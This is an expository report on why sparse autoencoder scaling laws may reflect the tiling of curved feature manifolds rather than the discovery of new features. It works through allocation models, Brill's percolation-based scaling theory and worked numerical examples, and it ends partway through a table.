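# How manifold tiling can distort sparse autoencoder scaling laws

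## What do sparse autoencoder scaling laws measure, and what is a feature manifold?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. The SAE has a dictionary of directions and reconstructs each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few of them. Since 2024, several groups have trained SAEs of very different sizes and found that the loss, which measures reconstruction error, falls roughly as a power law as the dictionary grows. This kind of relationship is called a scaling law. Researchers often interpret the curve as a sign that bigger dictionaries keep finding more of the concepts that the larger network uses.

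The curve could have another cause. If the network stores some of its concepts as curved shapes in several dimensions, a bigger dictionary can lower the loss by covering a few of these shapes more finely, while capturing hardly any more concepts.

### Activations, features and the autoencoder

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the activation vector, written x below. Its entries seldom correspond to single recognisable concepts. The usual explanation rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) took as the starting point for its study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. Under the superposition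 hypothesis, the network fits in more features than the space has dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly so. The overlap between features causes little interference as long as each input involves only a few of them.

An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. Its first layer, the encoder, computes

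z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where z is a list of N numbers, usually many more than x has, and σ is a simple function that sets most of them to zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The total number of latents, N, is the width of the SAE. Every latent has its own column in the matrix W_dec, its decoder direction, and the latent's value fixes how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training adjusts both layers to make the average of the following quantity as small as possible:

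‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the latents become more active, and λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the error. A larger λ leads to fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction.

SAE designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. An L1 SAE applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalizes the sum of the latents' values. A TopK SAE has no penalty term and instead keeps the k largest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) preferred TopK because the L1 penalty only approximates the number of active latents, which is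 the quantity to keep small, and also shrinks every positive activation toward zero.

This report uses "latent" for a unit of the SAE's dictionary and "feature" for a part of the network under study. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call the dictionary units "features". The distinction matters here because the question is whether latents and features match one to one.

### The published laws

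Training a wide SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, and the first scaling laws were meant to help researchers decide how to allocate it. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), an Anthropic team trained many SAEs on one layer of a four-layer transformer, varying the width and the number of training steps. The team said it had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so it used the training loss, squared error plus five times the L1 penalty, as a "useful proxy".

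Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. For each compute budget, they looked for the width and number of training steps that gave the lowest loss. This loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best width and number of steps also grew approximately as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used these trends to plan an SAE with 34 million latents, and also trained smaller ones with 1 and 4 million. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

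This law relates loss to compute, and it implies a law in width only indirectly. If loss falls as C^-a and the best width N grows as C^b, then loss falls as N^-(a/b) when each compute budget uses its best width. But the wider SAEs have then also had more training, so the exponent a/b reflects both width and training.

Gao and colleagues separated them. They worked with TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4, and they reported squared error in normalised form, so that a score of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. For SAEs trained to the best loss that a given budget allows, the conference version of their paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives the fit

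L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 C^-0.084

where C is the training compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's own pretraining took. The formula yields a loss of about 0.31 at a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and about 0.24 at a hundred-thousandth. The exponent is small. Ten times the compute removes about 18 percent of the part of the loss that can fall at all, and halving that part takes nearly 4,000 times the compute. The constant 0.09 is the floor, the loss that the fit predicts would remain however large the budget.

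They also trained SAEs until the loss stopped improving, which takes the training budget out of the picture and leaves width and sparsity. Here Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to both, with k for the number of active latents:

L(N, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln N − 0.042 ln k · ln N) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For any fixed k, the formula is a power law in N plus a floor, like the compute law. At k = 32, the power-law term scales as N^-0.16 and the floor is about 0.20. At k = 512, the term scales as N^-0.28 and the floor is about 0.16. Allowing more latents to be active at once therefore makes the curve steeper and lowers the floor, so both the exponent and the floor depend on the experimenter's choice of k as well as on GPT-4. Gao and colleagues restrict the formula to small k because reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the dimension of the activation vector.

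The floor also flattens the curve on a plot. Researchers commonly summarise a curve by its width exponent s, the slope of total loss against width on logarithmic axes. At k = 32 and a width of 100,000, the formula gives a total loss of about 0.43, and the floor makes up nearly half of it. The slope at that point is therefore only about 0.09, although the part of the loss that falls with width has an exponent of 0.16.

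It is less clear what makes up the floor. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, but including it substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case unstructured noise, that an SAE gets almost no better at reconstructing as it grows. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* starts from the same observation, that a power law plus a constant best describes how error changes with width. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* fits a scaling law for training data and finds that quality depends mainly on the number of distinct activations and much less on whether every training token is fresh.

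### Why the curve looks like a count of features

People often read these curves as showing that larger dictionaries discover more of a model's features. This is plausible because a language model represents more features than a small dictionary has entries for, and the loss keeps falling as entries are added. chanind-goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* states the common view that a larger dictionary can resolve more of "the model's repertoire".

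There is evidence for this view. Templeton and colleagues found what appears to be a systematic relationship in which rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before a latent represents them, as one would expect if added latents represented features in descending order of frequency. Gao and colleagues found that several measures of the quality of latents generally improved with width. And if every feature needs just one latent, a power law in feature frequency is enough to produce a power law in the loss.

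Still, the loss is an average over all inputs, so a one percent drop looks the same on the plot whether the SAE learned a latent for a rare feature it had missed or more closely fit a common feature it already represented. Gao and colleagues are wary of comparing errors across widths because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily. Anthropic likewise warned in an April 2024 note that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale". Neither warning explains what the extra latents would be doing if they were not finding new features, but feature manifolds offer one possible explanation.

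### Days of the week on a circle

The simplest features are discrete. Each is either present or absent and lies along one direction, so a single latent can represent it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) showed that some language model features don't fit this description. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, and so do the activations for the months of the year.

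A circle in a plane can't be treated as two ordinary features, one per axis, under a test from Engels and colleagues. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it splits into parts that are statistically independent or parts that never occur together. Their example of independent parts is latitude and longitude, and their example of parts that never occur together is "breed of dog", where only one option holds at a time. A circle meets neither condition. A point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are far from independent, and both are nonzero at almost every point.

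The models also appear to compute with these circles. Engels and colleagues tested this by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B modular arithmetic problems, such as adding a number of days to a weekday, and intervening on the circular representations. In Mistral 7B, the circle also represents time as continuous. This matters for scaling because a sparse autoencoder would need at most seven latents for seven isolated points, however they were arranged, but could use many more for a feature that also takes values between them.

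In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) write each activation vector as a sum of a few features, each with its own subspace. A feature is a feature manifold when its subspace has more than one dimension and its values form a continuous set there, typically a curved one. The manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent directions in which one can move along it. A circle has d = 1 because one can only move around it, although it needs a plane to contain it. A spherical surface has d = 2 and needs three dimensions.

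### Tiling

Michaud and colleagues trained small L1 SAEs only on points from a circle and varied the number of latents. Four latents are enough to represent every point, because if their decoder directions are 90 degrees apart, any point is a combination of the two nearest directions. With eight evenly spaced latents, neighbouring directions are 45 degrees apart, and each latent can be active on a shorter stretch of the circle. With 24, the spacing is 15 degrees, and the circle is divided into short arcs, each with its own latents. This covering of a feature manifold by many latents, each active on a small region, is called tiling.

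The loss fell slightly as the tiles got smaller, and it stopped improving only after dozens of latents covered the circle. This is mostly due to the sparsity penalty, as Engels and colleagues had already argued for two-dimensional features in general. If two latents span the plane, both must be active to reconstruct a point, and the penalty applies to both. Training is therefore likely to spread many latents over the plane, so that each point needs fewer active ones. Engels and colleagues relied on this to find circles, by searching for clusters of latents with similar decoder directions.

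None of the 24 latents represents the whole circle, so counting latents would give 24 features where the network has one. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from Goodfire, the company where Michaud and colleagues did their work, compares this to the proverb of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part and takes it for the whole animal. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with one latent active per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, but it would reveal no structure.

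People raised the worry informally before anyone had formulated it mathematically. One example, from an online discussion of SAEs, is a hypothetical image network with two internal variables, how tree-like a thing is and how big it is. Bushes, houses and firs occupy different regions of this two-dimensional space, so an SAE may well learn a latent for each. A larger dictionary might also separate checkerberry bushes from honeyberry bushes, which differ in size. Each latent would have a sensible name, but the network would still have only two variables. Someone replied that dictionaries are finite, so latents used for ever finer kinds of bush can't be used for anything else the network represents, and that this should limit the splitting in a model that does thousands of different things.

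Whether a latent is better used as another tile on a manifold or as the first latent for a rarer feature depends on which reduces the loss more. Michaud and colleagues formally modeled this tradeoff in September 2025, adapting a model that Ari Brill had proposed for neural networks in general. Their version divides a fixed number of latents, N, among features that differ in frequency and shape.

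## How does choosing a dictionary become a problem of allocating latents?

Training an SAE means setting every encoder weight and every decoder direction at once. In their 2025 model, Michaud and colleagues reduce this to one question: how many latents should each feature get? In symbols, the sum of features that makes up an activation vector is

x = Σ_i S_i f_i

Here f_i is a short list of numbers that gives the value of feature i, and S_i is a matrix that maps this list into the feature's subspace. For the day of the week, f_i would hold two numbers, the coordinates of a point on the circle. When feature i is absent, f_i is zero. Feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs, and every p_i is small, so only a few terms of the sum are nonzero for any input.

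Michaud and colleagues then assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Under these assumptions, the average loss is a sum with one term per feature. None of the assumptions holds exactly for real SAEs.

### Each latent responds to one feature

This assumption is enough to split the sparsity penalty by feature. L1 and L0 penalties are both sums over latents (L0 counts the active ones), so we can group their terms by feature, and an absent feature adds nothing. We can't split a TopK SAE's sparsity constraint this way, because the limit of k active latents applies jointly to all the features present on an input.

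Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs break the rule when one feature implies another. In an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" supplied the missing "starts with S" direction. They call this feature absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

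They reproduced it with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then changed the data so that a child feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, occurred only with a parent feature, present on 25 percent. The parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions.

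Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p11 be the fraction of inputs with both features and p10 the fraction with only the parent. In units of λ, the penalty is 2p11 + p10 with separate latents and p11 + p10 with absorption, which reconstructs the inputs equally well. In this example, the penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.25. This calculation allows the merged decoder direction to be longer than the others. If the penalty takes length into account, it is about 0.27 with absorption, which is still lower than with separate latents.

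So the loss no longer separates exactly by feature, even though the features are perpendicular. The count of features is less affected, because the parent and child still use two latents in total.

It fails when several features share one latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when that is cheaper, for a family such as fruits. Each child is a common parent direction plus a perpendicular part of its own, of length r. When k children are present at once, separate latents reconstruct them exactly at a cost of λk. A single parent latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of r²k. Sharing is therefore cheaper when

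λ ≥ r²k/(k − 1)

Sharing helps when two children are present only if the penalty reaches 2r². It never helps when only one is present, so one latent per feature remains the better choice for families whose members don't occur together.

### Decoder directions stay in their subspaces

The smallest possible test has one latent and two perpendicular features, present on 25 and 20 percent of inputs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained this SAE in *Feature Hedging*. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one and ignored the other, as the allocation model predicts.

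When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent's direction became a mixture of the two. Its cosine similarity with the rarer feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the more common one. This is called feature hedging. It happens because the squared error is lower when the latent reconstructs both features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly. A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging between features with a weak positive correlation, but not when one feature occurred only alongside the other.

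As an SAE gets wider, hedging lessens and absorption gets worse. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, hedging fell steeply with width but never reached zero. Because a scaling law compares SAEs of different widths, the model's errors change along the curve and could alter its slope as well as its height. The preference for common features is more robust, since the latent also mainly tracked the more common feature in the parent-child test.

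### Subspaces are perpendicular

If each latent's decoder direction lies in its feature's subspace, then so does the error in reconstructing that feature. Perpendicular errors add by Pythagoras's theorem:

‖x − x̂‖² = Σ_i ‖S_i f_i − x̂_i‖²

where x̂_i is the part of the reconstruction that comes from feature i's latents. Errors of length 0.3 and 0.4 on two features give a total squared error of 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If the errors point in directions with a cosine of 0.15, there is an extra term of 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036, and the total is 0.286. With a cosine of −0.15 it is 0.214.

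Superposition makes such overlaps unavoidable. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's largest overlap with any other averaged a cosine of about 0.15. Michaud and colleagues admit that real features aren't perpendicular but assume they are "for the sake of expedience".

One way to split the squared error without it requires very rare features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error is close to a sum over features when few enough inputs contain two or more features. For n features, each present on at most a fraction q of inputs, the approximation is off by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. With 1,000 features and q = 1/100,000, this bound is 0.0001C. With q = 1/1,000, it is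 C, which makes it almost uninformative.

The theorem requires q to be at most 1/n, so inputs contain at most one feature on average. SAEs for language models typically have dozens or hundreds of active latents per token. If those latents correspond even roughly to features, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to these SAEs. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a latent responding to several features.

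One latent per feature can still be a good solution when directions overlap. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet, and independent sparse features meet them whatever the angles between their directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves the stronger result that the true feature directions minimise the loss, but only for the narrower case of enough latents, extremely rare features and no positive overlaps. Superposition is therefore a bigger problem for the exact sum than for the idea that independent features each get a latent.

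### The allocation problem

With both parts of the loss split, all that remains is to average over inputs. Let n_i be the number of latents assigned to feature i. The per-feature loss curve L_i(n_i) is the lowest average loss that n_i latents can reach on inputs where the feature is present. The best SAE of width N then solves

minimise Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ_i n_i = N

This step doesn't require the features to be independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Correlations cause problems earlier in the argument, because they favor latents that mix features.

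A feature's priority for the next latent depends on how common the feature is and how much another latent would help reconstruct it. The feature's geometry affects that priority only through L_i.

### Discrete features

The simplest case is a discrete feature that has the value 1 when present. Without a latent, the SAE misses it completely and the squared error is 1. With one latent, the SAE can reconstruct it perfectly and pays only the sparsity cost λ. A second latent gains nothing. (An L1 SAE can do very slightly better by shrinking the latent's value, which gives a loss of λ − λ²/4, but this changes nothing below.)

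The first latent for feature i therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ), assuming λ is less than 1. The best SAE gives one latent to each of the N commonest features. The discovery count D(N), the number of features that have at least one latent, is then equal to N. Writing P for the sum of all the p_i, which is the average number of features per input, the loss is

L(N) = λP + (1 − λ) Σ_{i>N} p_i

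The floor is λP, the price of representing everything. The rest comes from features that don't yet have a latent. If frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^-(1+α), an integral approximates the remaining sum:

Σ_{i>N} i^-(1+α) ≈ N^-α / α

So the loss above the floor falls as N^-α, and its exponent is the frequency exponent.

With α = 1, λ = 0.1 and p_i = 0.1/i², the most common feature is present in 10 percent of inputs, the second in 2.5 percent, the third in 1.1 percent and the fourth in 0.6 percent. The floor is 0.0164.

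| Latents (N) | Features found | Total loss | Loss above floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0745 | 0.0580 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0520 | 0.0355 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0364 | 0.0199 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.0270 | 0.0106 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.0219 | 0.0055 |

With N = 4, the four covered features contribute 0.1 × 0.1424 = 0.0142 to the loss and the uncovered features contribute 0.0221, for a total of 0.0364 when summed before rounding. Moving the fourth latent to the fifth feature would raise the loss by 0.0020, and using it as a second latent for the most common feature would raise it by 0.0056.

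The last column nearly halves each time N doubles, as expected for α = 1. The floor again flattens the total loss. Between 8 and 16 latents, s is only about 0.30, so treating that slope as α would underestimate α by a factor of about three.

The floor here consists entirely of the sparsity penalty, and the squared error alone would fall to zero. Gao and colleagues found a floor in the squared error itself, so discrete features whose frequencies follow a power law can't fully explain their curves.

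Absorption barely affects the exponent. A latent for a child feature reduces the loss by up to p_i instead of p_i(1 − λ), because the SAE also avoids the parent's penalty. Some children may get a latent slightly earlier than they would based on frequency alone, but the reduction in loss still shrinks in proportion to frequency.

Latents for combinations of features are a more serious problem, and they don't require any hierarchy. Suppose the two most common features in the example are independent and perpendicular. They occur together on 0.25 percent of inputs. On those inputs, the L1 penalty is 2λ with separate latents, but would be only about 1.41λ with one latent pointing along the sum of the two features. Averaged over all inputs, this lowers the loss by about 0.00015, roughly as much as a latent for the 25th feature would. From about that point on, using some latents for combinations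 lowers the loss more than using them all for individual features, so D(N) falls below N even though every feature is discrete.

In Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries, which have latents to spare, the L1 penalty favours a single latent for each data point, or for each ray of data points that lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias. The rule of one latent per feature therefore describes SAEs that still have fairly common features left to learn.

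### The same argument for skills

The discrete case has the same mathematics as an earlier explanation of why larger neural networks perform better. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, the most useful quanta come first, and the frequencies with which they are used follow a power law. If each quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the inputs that need it, a network with the n commonest quanta has the loss

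L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^-α / (α ζ(α + 1))

where ζ(α + 1) is the constant that makes the frequencies sum to 1. Setting b = 1 and a = λ gives the SAE result, apart from the normalisation. Features take the place of quanta, and width takes the place of network size.

The quantization model avoids interactions by assuming that each prediction depends on at most one quantum, so the losses add up. An activation vector usually contains several features, so the SAE model needs them to lie in perpendicular subspaces. The one-quantum assumption may not hold for language models either. On most tokens, Michaud, Liu and colleagues saw the loss improve at several model sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute.

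They tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and the subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly even though performance on each subtask improved abruptly. The order was noisier when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the random starting weights affected which subtasks a network learned.

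*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later found that the quantization model can accurately predict the exponent for network size but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The SAE model is based only on the part about network size, so it is more reliable for SAEs trained until the loss stops improving than for those whose training budget grows with their width.

### Training may miss the best allocation

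The allocation model describes the lowest loss that an SAE of a given width could reach, but gradient descent may stop at a higher loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features, and its decoder direction points halfway between them. The other latent is dead, meaning it is never active. The summed squared error is 1, although a perfect solution exists. Training can get stuck there because the gradient is zero and neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. Tang and colleagues also prove that such points exist for a wide range of ways that latents can share features.

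Resetting dead latents to revive them lowered the final loss when Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B. But dead latents can't account for every failure. In synthetic tests reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), none of 200 trained SAEs recovered all the known features, despite nearly perfect reconstruction.

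If the same share of latents is wasted in every SAE, the loss is higher at every width but still falls as N^-α above its floor. If the wasted share grows with width, the number of useful latents grows more slowly than N, and the measured scaling curve is flatter than the feature frequencies alone would make it.

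## When do extra latents go to manifolds instead of new features?

A feature manifold may benefit from thousands of latents, because each one makes the tiles a little finer, while one latent is enough for a discrete feature. Suppose a manifold is present on 1 percent of inputs, already has 100 latents, and follows the per-feature loss curve L(n) = n^-0.5. One more latent lowers the average loss by about 0.01 × 0.5 × 100^-1.5, or 0.000005. The first latent on a discrete feature lowers the average loss by roughly the feature's frequency, if we ignore the sparsity penalty. So the manifold should get the next latent unless some uncovered feature occurs more often than once in 200,000 inputs.

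To find out what this leads to over millions of latents, Michaud and colleagues used the solution to the older problem of how a neural network should divide its capacity among the things it has to learn.

### Brill's theory of neural scaling

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) set out to unite two explanations of why a network's loss falls as a power law in its size. One is the quantization model of Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in which larger networks learn a greater number of discrete skills. The other, from Sharma and Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), is that a network maps its data onto a manifold of intrinsic dimension d and uses extra capacity to divide the manifold into smaller regions.

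The exponent follows from the geometry. Cutting a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes gives each one side length s = N^(-1/d). If the network predicts one constant value per small cube, its error is proportional to s, so the squared error falls as N^(-2/d). A network with ReLU units can instead fit a linear function in each region, which makes the error proportional to s² and the squared error fall as N^(-4/d). Halving the side length takes 2^d times as many regions, which is why high-dimensional manifolds give shallow curves.

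Sharma and Kaplan found exponents close to 4/d in small networks that they trained to imitate other networks. Language models fit less well. The measured exponent for GPT-type models would imply about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. The theory allows this because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, so it doesn't predict the exponent precisely.

Brill's model starts with a grid of all possible inputs. Two neighbouring points are linked if the same function should handle both. Brill assumes that the links are random because the input format has no built-in relation to the structure of the task. Linked points form clusters, and percolation theory describes how large these clusters are. With few links, every cluster is limited in size. Beyond a critical fraction of links, one giant cluster contains most of the linked points. At the critical fraction, cluster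 sizes follow a power law, and on a grid of six or more dimensions the size of the kth largest cluster is proportional to k^-2.

A cluster adds to the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so cluster sizes correspond to feature frequencies in an SAE, with α = 1. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) also connects a cluster's size to its usefulness for prediction. Each cluster is a fractal, and its intrinsic dimension is 4 on these high-dimensional grids.

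Brill then combines the two older theories in one formula. If a network gives n_k units of capacity to the kth cluster, that cluster contributes

k^-(1+α) · n_k^(-c/d)

to the loss, where c is 2 for a piecewise constant fit and 4 for a ReLU network. The best network puts each unit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. The largest cluster gets the first units. Once its gains have shrunk enough, the second largest starts to receive some too, and so on down the list.

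When c/d is much larger than α, a cluster needs little capacity before the network models it well. The loss then depends on how many clusters the network models and falls as N^-α, as in the quantization model. When c/d is much smaller than α, the few largest clusters take up most of the capacity, and the loss falls as N^(-c/d), as Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts. For ReLU networks, Brill's theory gives α = 1 and c/d = 4/4 = 1, exactly on the border between these two cases.

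Brill tested the theory with nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a point's value from the closest training example and has c = 2. Among 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units of capacity between simulated clusters, the best were close to the division the theory predicted. The loss curves also matched the theory, but only after Brill fitted a separate scale factor, between 1 and about 20, to each cluster.

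The evidence from neural networks is weaker. *Investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, a follow-up project that Brill mentored, placed a single cluster in ordinary space and measured how fast the loss fell. Nearest-neighbour regression gave a slope of −0.49, close to the theory's prediction of −0.5. Neural networks gave slopes of about −0.7 and −0.5 where the theory predicts −1, and came closer to −1 only over short ranges. This casts some doubt on the value of c/d for trained networks, but the SAE model uses only the rule for dividing capacity, which doesn't depend on that value.

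### The best allocation of latents

In the SAE version, features replace clusters, latents replace units of capacity, and the tiling exponent β replaces c/d. Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies follow p_i ∝ i^-(1+α) and, for simplicity, that every feature has the same loss curve, L(n) = n^-β. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes "shattering", in which separate latents cover separate pieces of a manifold, from "dilution", in which the latents overlap heavily. The allocation model treats both alike if they give the same L(n), because the arrangement of the tiles affects the model only through that curve.

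Leaving out a constant factor in the frequencies, the problem is to

minimise Σ_i i^-(1+α) n_i^-β, subject to Σ_i n_i = N

If we let n_i take fractional values, a Lagrange multiplier μ turns this into one condition per feature:

β i^-(1+α) n_i^-(1+β) = μ

The left side is the amount by which one more latent on feature i would lower the loss. At the best allocation it must be the same for every covered feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would help. Solving for n_i gives

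n_i ∝ i^-γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

γ controls how strongly the allocation favours common features. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.36, so the most common feature gets 2.6 times as many latents as the second and 23 times as many as the tenth.

The list of covered features ends where the allocation drops to about one latent. The rank of that last feature is the discovery count, D. Setting n_D = 1 fixes the constant, so n_i = (D/i)^γ, and the total is

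N = D^γ · Σ_{i≤D} i^-γ

The loss follows from the same condition. Multiplying it by n_i/β shows that each covered feature's remaining loss is proportional to its number of latents, so a feature that holds 30 percent of the latents also causes 30 percent of the loss on covered features. Adding up the covered features and the uncovered ones gives

L(N) ≈ N · D^-(1+α) + D^-α/α

Both D and L therefore depend on how the sum of i^-γ behaves as D grows.

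### The tiling regime

If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum converges. With γ = 1.36 it approaches 3.35 however many terms we add. N is then proportional to D^γ, which means that

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

The exponent is less than 1, so the number of discovered features grows more slowly than the dictionary and D(N)/N tends to zero. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. In the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most common feature takes up about 30 percent of all latents at any large width, and the ten most common take up about 65 percent. A dictionary of 100 million latents covers only about 300,000 features.

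The loss curve looks like a normal power law, but its exponent comes from the tiling of common manifolds. Since D^(1+α) is proportional to N^(1+β), the first term of the loss falls as N^-β. The second term, from features without a latent, falls faster and soon contributes little.

### The discovery regime

If α is less than β, then γ is less than 1 and the sum diverges. It grows approximately as D^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), so the many rare features together outweigh the few common ones. Substituting this into the formula for N gives

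D(N) ≈ (1 − γ)N = N(β − α)/(1 + β)

The number of features discovered now grows in proportion to width, and both terms of the loss fall as N^-α, the same law as for discrete features. Common manifolds still receive more latents as the SAE grows, but each one's share of the dictionary shrinks toward zero.

In the discovery regime, the SAE discovers features at a steady rate as latents are added, but that rate can be well below one feature per latent. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, it discovers one feature for every four latents in the limit.

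The exact rate also depends on how the model treats a cluster's first unit of capacity. Brill assigns a loss of 1 both to a cluster with no capacity and to a cluster with one unit, so the first unit doesn't reduce the loss. If we take this literally, covering a feature is worthwhile only when it gets at least (1 + β)^(1/β) latents, which is between 2 and 2.72 for any β up to 1. The counts above would then fall by half or more, but the exponents would stay the same, so the exponents are more reliable.

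### Near the boundary

When α equals β, γ is 1 and the sum is approximately ln D. It still diverges, but so slowly that it's hard to distinguish from a convergent sum. The relation becomes N ≈ D ln D, and the discovered share of the dictionary falls as 1/ln D.

Brill gives an equation for D that covers all three cases, with an integral in place of the sum. The table applies it to α = 0.5 and three nearby values of β. The loss slope is the average between widths of 1 million and 100 million.

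| β | D/N at N = 10^6 | D/N at N = 10^8 | D/N in the limit | Loss slope | Slope in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 6.4% | 0 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 12.0% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The top row is in the tiling regime and the bottom row is in the discovery regime, but the discovered share falls in both. At 100 million latents, the share in the bottom row is still well above its limit. If α and β were this close, it would be hard to tell the regimes apart from a hundredfold range of widths, even if we could count the discovered features directly.

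The slopes are also too shallow. With β = 0.4, the sum hasn't finished converging, so the measured slope of 0.35 is lower than both α and β. Reading an exponent off the curve would therefore give the wrong value for both the frequencies and the manifolds.

### Two explanations for the same slope

Far from the boundary, the slope is more accurate and equals the smaller of α and β, but the curve still doesn't show which of the two is smaller.

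A loss that falls as N^-0.3 could come from features with α = 0.3 and β = 1, in which case a dictionary 100 times as wide finds 100 times as many features. It could also come from α = 1 and β = 0.3, in which case D(N) grows as N^0.65 and the same expansion finds only 20 times as many. Subtracting the floor correctly and measuring the exponent to three decimal places wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both give the same exponent.

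The published curves have this ambiguity. The exponent of 0.16 that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 with 32 active latents might describe how quickly feature frequencies fall or how quickly the loss on some common manifolds falls. A smooth power law supports one of these mechanisms only if we have a separate estimate of the other exponent.

### One manifold among discrete features

The derivation makes every feature a manifold, which is surely too pessimistic, so Michaud and colleagues simulated a much milder case. Only the most common feature was a manifold, with L(n) = n^-β, and the rest were discrete. Feature frequencies had α = 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

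A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, gives nearly the same count. Measure frequencies relative to the manifold's, so that the manifold has frequency 1 and the feature of rank i has frequency i^-(1+α). Suppose the manifold has n latents and the SAE has also covered m discrete features. Another latent on the manifold would lower the loss by about βn^-(1+β). Using it on the next discrete feature would lower the loss by about m^-(1+α). At the best allocation these are equal, so

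n = β^(1/(1+β)) · m^((1+α)/(1+β))

and N = n + m. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this becomes n ≈ 0.123 m^1.36, and solving for m gives:

| Width (N) | Latents on the manifold | Discrete features found | Features per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
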